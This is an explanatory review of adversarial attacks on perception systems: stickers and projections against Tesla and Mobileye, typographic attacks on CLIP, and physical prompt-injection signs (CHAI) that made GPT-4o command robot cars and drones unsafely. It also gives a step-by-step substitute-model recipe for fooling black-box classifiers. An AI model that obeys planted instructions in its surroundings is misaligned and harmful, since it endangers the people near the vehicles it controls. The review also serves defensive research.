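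The rules have the opposite effect on an attack that makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. If a poster produces a false stop sign in only 15% of frames, and the errors are independent, a car that needs just one detection will register the false sign 96% of the time, while a car that takes a majority vote will almost never register it. The one-detection rule that makes real signs hard to hide can therefore make a car more likely to accept false ones.

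### Tesla's wipers and lane markings

Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security team, tested a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5. The researchers had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it images and read the results. They used this access to develop their attacks, but the finished attacks on the wipers and lane recognition did not require it.

Tesla's automatic wipers relied on a camera instead of a rain sensor. A neural network scored each picture taken through the windscreen from 0 to 1 for how likely the glass was to be wet. The researchers altered a digital image almost invisibly, which raised its score from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the wipers. They could not reproduce that change physically, so they showed pictures on a screen in front of the car and used the car's response to improve them. This also started the wipers.

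In the lane test, the researchers first tried to keep the system from detecting a lane marking. They succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice them. They concluded that lane recognition was robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many worn and partly covered markings.

The researchers next tested whether a system that can recognise a lane from worn markings would also detect one where there was none. They put a few small stickers on the road at a junction, and the car, steering itself in Autosteer mode, followed them into the oncoming lane. The paper shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate for this test.

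Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its findings. Tesla dismissed the wiper test because it involved a television directly in front of the windscreen, and noted that the feature was still in beta and that drivers could control the wipers manually. It said the lane test was not a real-world concern either, because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. This is reasonable for an attentive driver with time to react, but Tesla did not dispute that the car followed the stickers.

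### A 35 mph sign read as 85

Later in 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. In a project published the next year, the security company McAfee looked for a car that would act on a misread sign. Its researchers started with stop signs but switched to speed-limit signs because cars did not yet brake automatically for stop signs.

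One research team tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X with the first generation of Autopilot hardware, which used a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. Stickers that the team had designed using its own classifier made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. The team then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and found that a single short strip of black tape was enough to cause the same misreading.

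The tape test is weak evidence about subtle perturbations, because the tape changed the shape of a digit. According to Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool a person too. McAfee's researchers reported that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. But even a person who misread the sign would probably doubt that the limit on a 35 mph road was 85, whereas the car did not check whether the limit was plausible.

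Drivers could set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read, so the misreading could change the car's speed. With a researcher at the wheel, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. This worked only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, so an attacker would have needed an unsuspecting driver to do the same.

MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour". This contradicts McAfee's account, in which the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The article also reported that the earlier stop-sign stickers had fooled a self-driving car, but they had fooled only a classifier.

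Tesla acknowledged the findings but told McAfee it would not fix the problem on that generation of hardware. Mobileye said it had designed the camera to assist a human driver, and that autonomous vehicles would also use other data, such as crowdsourced maps. A map that gave the limit as 35 would probably have exposed this error. The attack failed on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, though McAfee described this test as very limited. New Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed-limit signs.

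### Pictures that appear for half a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used pictures that appeared only briefly, unlike the tape and road stickers, which stayed in place. These "phantoms" were ordinary pictures of people, cars and road signs, shown by a projector or on a screen, so the attack needed no optimisation and no knowledge of the car's machine-learning model.

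The team tested a Tesla Model X with version 2.5 of the Autopilot hardware, another with version 3, and a Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but does not control the car. At night, a projected pedestrian made the version 2.5 Tesla brake. Projected signs made the Mobileye device report the wrong speed limit.

For a later test, the team added a stop sign to a video advertisement. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, describe playing the video on a television beside a road on their university campus to imitate a hacked billboard. They switched on Autopilot at the start of the road, and when the stop sign appeared for half a second, the car stopped in the middle of the road. The project's web page gives the time as 125 milliseconds, but that seems to be the figure for the Mobileye device. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article reposted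 by Ben-Gurion University, reports that an image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool Tesla's system reliably.

The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could have shown that there was no solid object where the camera detected one. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla chose to be cautious, and Nassi argued that a car that ignored anything its other sensors had not confirmed would probably have some accidents. Charlie Miller, who led autonomous-vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, disagreed, saying that driverless cars with LiDAR had solved this problem and that the phantoms would not have fooled most of them. Neither side had direct evidence, because Nassi and colleagues did not test such a car.

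Nassi and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses only the camera. Four small neural networks analyse an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings to classify it as real or phantom. In the team's tests, the defence detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

Both companies had dismissed the first round of tests. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* quotes Mobileye telling the researchers there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the system had seen a picture of a sign and recognised it. That describes the sign reader fairly, but the system still gave a driver a false speed limit.

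*Phantom Menace*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that Tesla declined to comment on the test car's behaviour because the researchers had changed its internal settings to switch on an experimental stop-sign feature. This objection applies to the early stop-sign tests, since customers' cars did not have the feature switched on, but not to the test with the projected pedestrian.

Tesla responded to the billboard tests by saying that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Mirsky answered that people did not use it that way. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) tested attacks on adaptive cruise control with a human driver and automatic emergency braking as safeguards, and stressed the importance of both. But neither safeguard is designed for a car that stops when it shouldn't. The driver can override the braking, but the car may already have slowed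 sharply in front of traffic.

### Known stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

The product tests showed that attacks could change what a car did, but each test covered only a few vehicles, and the researchers chose attacks suited to those vehicles. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues examined how often published stop-sign attacks would make a complete driving system run the sign.

The researchers put a virtual car on a simulated San Francisco street and randomly removed its detections of the sign at the rates the attacks had hidden it in their videos of printed signs. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of the video frames at a given distance, the simulator removed 60% of the detections at that distance. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

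They tested five combinations of attack and detector, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack. At speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, no attack made it run an altered one. The tracker always began following the sign before the car reached its braking distance, and did not lose it soon enough to prevent the stop.

A weakness of the simulation is that it removes detections at random, ignoring the similarity between neighbouring frames. Real misses may come in long runs, which are more likely to make a tracker drop a sign. This probably matters little for Zhao and colleagues' stickers at 30 mph, because they rarely fooled YOLO v3 just beyond the braking distance. It could matter more for attacks that hid the sign about half the time at that distance.

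Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that mattered. Earlier designers had often given every sign size equal weight in simulation, but a car approaching at a steady speed takes more frames while the sign looks small. The number of frames at each size s is proportional to 1/s². For example, a sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 m is 60 wide at 20 m and 120 wide at 10 m. Choosing sizes evenly between 30 and 120 puts two-thirds of the simulated images in the last 10 m of this approach, where the car takes only a third of its frames.

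The new designs used this distribution and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector would miss even an ordinary sign. On average, they made the car run the sign in about 70% of trials. The rate varied with the detector and speed, from 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph to 100% for the same detector at 35 mph.

At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 had never made the car run the sign. The redesign raised the attack's average success rate per frame from 41% to 62%, but at 20–25 m, just before the car had to brake, it raised the rate from 12% to 93%.

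The result also depended on the car's tracker and braking. When Wang and colleagues tried three tracker settings and two braking strengths at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in 18% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 98%. All of the original attack's successes came with gentler braking, which takes longer to stop the car and so requires it to detect the sign from farther away. The finding that existing attacks had no effect therefore applies only to one particular car design.

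It does not apply to pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt in the same simulator, and the car hit the wearer in 47% of runs with the original design and 82% with a redesigned one. But the detection rates in these tests came from digitally altered video, and real shirts had worked less well than digital ones in Xu and colleagues' own tests.

### Four production cars on a rooftop

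For their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They printed stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs altered with three published attacks, each designed on two public detectors. They didn't know what models the cars used, so every attack had to transfer from the public detectors to the cars' unknown models.

The researchers tested each car on the roof of a car park with the signs it could read. They started about 50 m from a sign and drove towards it at 5 mph. A trial was one complete drive past a sign, and the attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They ran three trials for each combination of car, sign and attack.

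All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations, both involving a stop sign and the same car, fooled the car in all three trials. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other detectors. One of the three attacks, published in 2022, had worked on an unnamed commercial vehicle in its designers' own test but failed on all four cars.

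Three trials give little information about any single combination, since an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three with a probability of one in eight. But 84 failures across the 28 combinations are good evidence that the attacks generally did not transfer to these cars.

The researchers estimated that their results applied to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only four models. They told the manufacturers what they had found but did not publish which result belonged to which model.

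Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. They tested this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work almost continuously as the car approaches.

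But memory cannot explain the whole result. The car that did not store signs for even 20 seconds, the shortest time tested, still recognised the stop sign in every trial, and the only car the attacks fooled did store signs. Differences between the cars' detectors must also have mattered, but the researchers could not examine them.

The low speed also gave the cars far more chances to detect the sign than they would have in normal driving, since covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The two successful attacks therefore worked under harder conditions, and the 28 failures are somewhat weaker evidence that the cars would resist such attacks at normal speed. However, the test measured only what appeared on the dashboard. None of the cars ran a stop sign because of an attack, and a driver looking at the road could still have seen the sign.

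### Why inventing a sign is easier than hiding one

Wang and colleagues also worked out what memory does to success rates measured frame by frame. They divided the approach into short intervals, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the car can detect an ordinary sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, the number of intervals is

m = d / (v · t)

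At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with d = 30 m and t = 0.45 seconds, m is about 5. An attack that hides a sign has to succeed in every interval, while one that invents a sign has to succeed in only one. If the success rate in each interval is f, the chances of fooling the car are

hiding: fᵐ  inventing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and m = 5, the hiding attack fools the car 3% of the time and the inventing attack 97% of the time. For attacks whose success varies with distance, Wang and colleagues multiplied the rates measured at each distance.

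They applied it to new outdoor measurements of the published attacks, averaging over three speeds and a range of storage times. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid a sign from YOLO v2 in 57% of frames, but had only a 6.6% chance of hiding it from a car with memory. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack worked on YOLO v3 in 87% of frames and had a 45% chance of working on the car. Their other attack, which makes the detector report a stop sign that isn't there, succeeded in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack but had an 88% chance of fooling the car.

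These are estimates, not results from cars. They are based on the assumptions that the intervals are independent and that an attack's chance of working for a whole interval equals the share of frames in which it works. Hiding a sign is even harder than the formula suggests if the car stores the sign after detecting it in a single frame, but it may be easier if errors tend to last for many frames.

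Still, the product tests fit the general pattern. Tencent's team had trouble hiding a lane marking but needed only a few stickers to make the car detect a false one, and a phantom stop sign had to appear for only half a second. DiffSign, the most successful sign attack of late 2025, also creates false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes tests of it on cars from two leading brands. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that resembled street art or logos but that a car would recognize as a sign.

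The two targets were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "children crossing" sign. The researchers drove past each picture ten times, moving the car away between trials to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen in 97% of trials. This result is much stronger evidence about products than the attack's results on public detectors, although two cars are a small sample.

The disguise was less successful. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, and only 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life. A driver might therefore notice something odd without connecting it to the number on the dashboard.

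The researchers did not test whether either car would slow down. In a simulation, a DiffSign picture made a driving system stop for a false stop sign in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. DiffSign fooled the detector from much farther away than the earlier pictures, which worked only from nearby, too late to affect the car's plan. A production car's braking would depend on how its maker connects the sign reader to the speed control, as it did in McAfee's test.

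In late 2025, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) described another attack in *The Outline of Deception*. They put patches round the edges of traffic signs, leaving the numbers and symbols visible. The attack succeeded up to 90% of the time, and printed signs also worked at various distances and angles. But it was tested on four sign classifiers, not complete cars, so the results don't account for the detection and tracking that protected the cars in Wang and colleagues' tests.

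### The record on public roads

All the effects described here come from researchers' own tests. Tesla told Tencent's team in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in the team's report. The following year, Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research team, said it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use the tape attack outside of research before cars were truly autonomous.

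Neither statement shows whether anyone has attacked a car this way since. Tesla was defending its product and could have known only about cases that customers reported or that it found in its records. Povolny was making a prediction about cars that still had a driver to correct their mistakes.

An attack might also be hard to confirm. Investigators who found tape on a sign might take it for ordinary vandalism. A projected image leaves nothing at the scene, so they would probably need the car's recordings to tell an attack from an unexplained stop.

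## Printed words that mislead models

Designing adversarial patches and stickers usually requires a computer, but if a model has learned to read, handwritten words can sometimes mislead it just as well.

In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text from the internet. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other half turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and the text belong together. To classify a picture, a user supplies possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose list is most similar to the picture's. While training CLIP, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it was also learning to read words in the pictures.

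### A label on an apple

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues put handwritten labels on several common objects. In the best-known example, they put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack.

A few labelled objects don't show how often such attacks work, so the team also tested them digitally. Software wrote a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and an attack succeeded if it changed the top label to the intended one. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these examples:

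| Word added | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attack had a 97% success rate, but the team had searched for words that worked well, so a word chosen at random would probably do worse. They gave no success rate for handwritten labels.

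They attributed this to "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, single units that respond to a concept in any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, so writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog can make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

A simplified example shows how a written word can change the label CLIP gives a picture. Suppose CLIP described every picture with two numbers, one for "clock" and one for "taxi". A photo of a clock gets (1, 0), and adding a note with the word "taxi" changes this to (1, 1.3). CLIP compares these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The picture's similarity to "clock", (1, 0), falls from 1 to 1/√(1² + 1.3²) ≈ 0.61, and its similarity to "taxi", (0, 1), rises from 0 to 0.79.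 The label changes to "taxi" even though the picture's "clock" number is still 1.

*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, locates part of this process in the later layers of CLIP's vision half, where certain components copy information about written words into the summary that CLIP compares with the labels. The weakness persists across model sizes.

The choice of labels also matters. CLIP had to choose from a list that had no label for an apple with a piece of paper on it reading "iPod". People who later experimented with CLIP found that wording the labels more carefully made these errors much less common. So CLIP had often detected both the apple and the paper in the original test.

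### Sticky notes and newer models

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested handwriting on a larger scale in *SCAM*. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, producing 1,162 pictures of 660 kinds of object. For comparison, the team digitally covered the writing in a second copy of each picture. The model then had to choose between the object and the written word.

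Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, visible handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes lowered it more. When the team replaced the handwriting with digital text, accuracy fell by an average of 36 points, so digital tests somewhat overstate the effect of a real note on these models.

The team also tested large vision-language models, which connect a vision model like CLIP's to a language model that can answer questions and follow instructions. These are some of the results:

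| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| One of OpenAI's CLIP models | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

Both LLaVA models use the CLIP model in the first row to process pictures, so a better language model seems to make up for much of the weakness in the vision model. Size alone doesn't guarantee this, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters got only 71% right. The results for GPT-4o suggest that the problem of misidentified objects was nearly solved by 2025, but misidentification isn't the only danger that printed words pose.

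### Evidence and instructions

A model can also err by following printed words as instructions. This differs from labelling an apple "iPod", where the model treats the printed word as evidence of what the object is. A model that follows a sign's instruction to drive on, despite recognising pedestrians on the crossing, has identified everything correctly.

The second error is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model processes. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses, describes the physical version, in which the instructions are on an object such as a poster or sign and reach the model through a camera.

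The structure of vision-language models helps explain why this works. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write it as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the picture and p is the text prompt from the user or developer. The functions f_v and f_t turn them into numbers, which the language model f_l processes together to produce the answer y. The operator's instructions and the words on a sign are therefore part of the same input, and nothing in the formula makes the model follow only the operator's.

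A model that reads better can be more likely to make this error. Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script, such as Chinese, with its meaning. Burbano and colleagues used signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English to get GPT-4o to choose a left turn across a crossing. These three results are single examples, but they suggest that an attacker could use a language that few people nearby understand.

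### Signs for drones and cars

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Embodied AI is AI that controls a machine such as a robot or drone. The attacker can show the machine a sign but can't touch the machine or break into its software. The attack is black-box, though the attacker knows the machine's task and the developer's prompt, and can query the model beforehand.

Plain signs did not always work. In one example, a driving model correctly ignored a sign telling it to go, but obeyed the same word in different colours. Burbano and colleagues therefore optimised the signs in two stages. First, a language model suggested short phrases, the software tried them on the target model, and the results guided the next suggestions. Then the software sampled combinations of phrase and colour, kept the most successful, and sampled more like them. The finished signs are still ordinary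 readable text.

They tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks:

- **Landing:** a drone in an emergency must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about a car's surroundings, must choose an action.
- **Tracking:** CloudTrack, a drone system, must find a particular police car, and the attacker puts lettering on a civilian car.

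The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a vision-language model chooses the text and its position separately for each picture.

| Task | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
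| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 14.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

Press reports, including The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, gave success rates of 68.1% for landing and 81.8% for driving, and other reports added 95.5% for tracking. These rates match the paper's figures for GPT-4o on the pictures used to design the signs.

A trial succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The team added the signs digitally to images from a simulator or, for driving, to real street photographs, so no sign was printed and no vehicle moved. The signs remained effective against GPT-4o on new pictures, which is good evidence that they did not depend on one exact view. InternVL's success rate overstates the effect of the signs, because on the new driving pictures it gave the attacker's answer 33% of the time without a sign, and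 adding one raised that by only about 18 percentage points.

SceneTAP is also a limited baseline, because it gets one attempt per picture while CHAI can learn from its failures. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing picture, success rose to 84% on those pictures but fell to 48% on new ones. They also tried a patch without words, but on a different model. It worked in 10% of landing trials, or 40% when it covered 64% of the picture. Neither baseline was a plain sign with obvious wording, so these comparisons don't show how much the optimisation helped.

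### From an answer to a movement

Two further tests came closer to testing a working machine. In one, run in a flight simulator, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs until the team put a sign on the other, which diverted the drone in 92% of runs. The sign changed what the whole system did, though only in simulation.

The other test used a small robot car with a front camera and printed signs. A second robot car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 4.3% of the time, compared with 87.8% with a sign on the second car and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

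Burbano and colleagues define success here as making the car drive into the obstacle, but they describe evaluating the attack on photos taken from different positions and in different light, so the percentages seem to count commands rather than collisions. They removed the signs for the comparison without an attack. A sign with irrelevant words would have been a better control, since any new object might change the model's answer a little.

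In one explanation of its answer, GPT-4o wrote that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, but that the sign meant it was safe to proceed. If that explanation reflects what actually caused the answer, the model was closer to accepting a false statement than to obeying an order. The landing sign also made a false claim about safety, and the lettering in the tracking task misidentified a car, much as the label on the apple misidentified the fruit. Of the three main tasks, only driving clearly tests whether a model will follow a stranger's instruction.

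The tracking result need not conflict with GPT-4o's 97% accuracy on the sticky notes. A note reading "taxi" is poor evidence that a clock is a taxi, but people normally recognise a police car by its lettering, and some might have made the same mistake.

### How far this applies to vehicles in service

None of these experiments used a production car or a commercial drone. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article on the car site The Drive, Ismail (2026) says the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. Ismail points out that a car that misses a stop sign can still detect cross traffic and brake. A sign could override that safeguard only if the language model made the final decision. If separate software had checked each command for a possible collision, the robot car could have stayed where it was despite the order to proceed.

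The attack matters more for machines that do let a vision-language model choose their actions, and later tests have found such machines vulnerable too. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports over 80% success on a ground vehicle with a camera, without querying the target model beforehand. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried 20 written messages on models directing a robot that sorted objects. Some messages redefined the task, and others pretended to come from someone in authority. The team concluded that signs people can read pose a real risk to such robots. How often a sign works depends heavily on the model and the task, though. Even CHAI's optimised signs had success rates from 51% to 95.5% on new pictures.

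### Ignoring the right words

Several defences target the first error by making vision models rely less on writing. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes changing the parts of CLIP that respond to text, without retraining it. This improved CLIP's classifications under attack and the answers of several larger models built on similar vision models. Swapping in a more robust vision model may not be enough. When Westerhoff and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, robustness did not clearly improve and overall performance fell.

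For the second error, Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text out of images or commands, training models to resist such signs, and adapting the certified defences against patches, but they did not test these ideas. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences. Warning the model in its prompt was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, a two-stage check was 85–100% effective, and masking all text in the picture was 100% effective.

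Masking text may suit a sorting robot that never needs to read, but a car that couldn't read would miss genuine road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates the problem using a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. Asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, the robot ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. It also refused a legitimate request when a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The study's defence, which checks whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly. But an attacker can also write a relevant sign, such as one that falsely marks a roof as safe for a drone looking for a roof to land on.

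## Attacks on deployed software, and what real attackers do

Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars, cameras and robots described so far. Real attackers are easier to observe in software, because people try every day to make money by getting past spam filters, malware detectors and identity checks. If criminals use the methods that researchers have developed, those methods should appear in attacks on software first.

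A company that runs a model on its own servers usually keeps the weights secret and shows outsiders only the model's answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) found that those answers can be enough for an attacker to fool the model.

### Training a copy of the model

Their method is a substitute-model attack, like the one Biggio and colleagues had used on PDF detectors in 2013. But Papernot and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who has only a handful of images and sees the target's top label without any percentages. This attacker gets the target to label the training data:

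1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. For handwritten digits, ten pictures of each digit are enough, or 100 in all.
2. Choose a type of model that suits the task.
3. Send every picture to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the copy on the labelled pictures.
5. Make a new picture from each existing one, add the new pictures to the collection and go back to step 3.
6. After several rounds, compute adversarial examples on the copy and send them to the target.

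The attack depends on choosing good pictures in step 5. Nobody could query every possible image, and when the team tried random noise, the copy failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They used this formula instead:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

Here y is the label that the target gave to the picture x, F_y is the copy's score for that label, and λ is the step size, set to 0.1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it is used to find informative queries for the target.

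Suppose a picture has two pixels, both with a value of 0.5, and the target labels it "3". If brightening the first pixel raises the copy's score for "3" and brightening the second lowers it, the new picture is (0.6, 0.4). The copy gives this picture a higher score for "3". If the target labels it "8", the copy was wrong about how the label changes in that direction, and the next round of training can correct it.

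Each round doubles the collection, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the team also tried a version that added only 400 new pictures in each round after the third, for a total of 2,000 after six.

The copy doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its decision boundaries roughly match the target's. One copy, whose training started from digits the team had drawn on a laptop trackpad, recognised only 67% of test digits, but 79% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target.

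### Handwritten digits on three commercial services

MetaMind, Amazon and Google each offered a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data and then answered queries. Papernot and colleagues uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to each service and attacked the resulting classifier. They couldn't see what kind of model the service had chosen. They altered 10,000 test digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted an attack as successful if the service gave the altered digit any wrong label.

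MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits. The copy in that test began with 150 pictures and went through six rounds, which comes to 9,600 queries if every round doubled the collection. For Amazon and Google, the team trained two kinds of copy, a neural network and a simpler linear model called logistic regression:

| Service | Queries | Success with a neural-network copy | Success with a logistic-regression copy |
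|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 2,000 | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

People usually quote figures of 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, both after 800 queries. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression, which helps explain why the simpler copy did so well there with few queries.

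These rates include ordinary mistakes, since the services also mislabelled 5–8% of unaltered digits, but that makes little difference to the result. A more important limitation is that the team had created the models it attacked, using small greyscale images with only ten possible labels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service it used was for training models on customers' own data, and was separate from Cloud Vision, Google's ready-made image recogniser. So the experiment shows that an attacker can copy a model without knowing how it works, but it doesn't show that anyone could have copied Google's own product with 800 queries.

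Harder tasks lowered the success rate. Papernot and colleagues also attacked a classifier they had trained on their own computer to recognize 43 kinds of road sign, and 64–69% of the examples transferred at the same perturbation limit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

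The substitute attack also exposed a flaw in some defences. Training can flatten a model's gradient around ordinary inputs, so that a white-box attacker can't use the gradient to find changes that fool the model, even though such changes still exist. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. They trained a digit classifier on examples altered by up to 0.15 and attacked it with changes of up to 0.3. The white-box attack fooled it only 10% of the time, but examples made using an undefended copy fooled it 39% of the time, because the copy's gradient still pointed towards changes that worked. When they trained the classifier on examples altered by up to 0.3, examples from the copy fooled it only 1.3% of the time.

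### An antivirus program and a spam filter

If a company sells its detector to the public, an attacker can take the product apart instead of querying it from outside. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used machine learning to score files. Skylight studied the program and found that it had a strong bias towards one video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

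Skylight's researchers copied text from the game and added it to the end of malicious files. According to Skylight's announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, this worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance disputed the description of the method as a "universal bypass". A vulnerability note by Jonathan Spring records that the company acknowledged and patched the weakness on 21 July, three days after Skylight published it.

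Skylight found the weakness by reverse engineering, not by optimising a perturbation. Raff and colleagues describe the method as a rediscovery of the spammers' trick of adding well-chosen words to a message, which Dalvi and colleagues had modelled in 2004. Raff and colleagues treat the Cylance case as a responsible disclosure, where attackers would have had a clear motive to use the method but may never have used it for a crime.

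A second product case did involve a copied model. Researchers noticed that Proofpoint's spam filter left information about its decisions in the emails it processed. They used this information to train a substitute model, then transferred an attack from the substitute to the real filter, which was in everyday use. This is close to Papernot and colleagues' method. But the researchers attacked only one part of Proofpoint's detection system, and Raff and colleagues judge the overall risk low because the other parts still worked.

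### Fake faces at a tax office

The best-known crime in this field needed no such research. In 2021 Chinese media reported that a group in Shanghai had fooled the face check on a government tax platform. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. It used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent the platform a video instead of its camera feed. After passing the check, the group used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices to clients.

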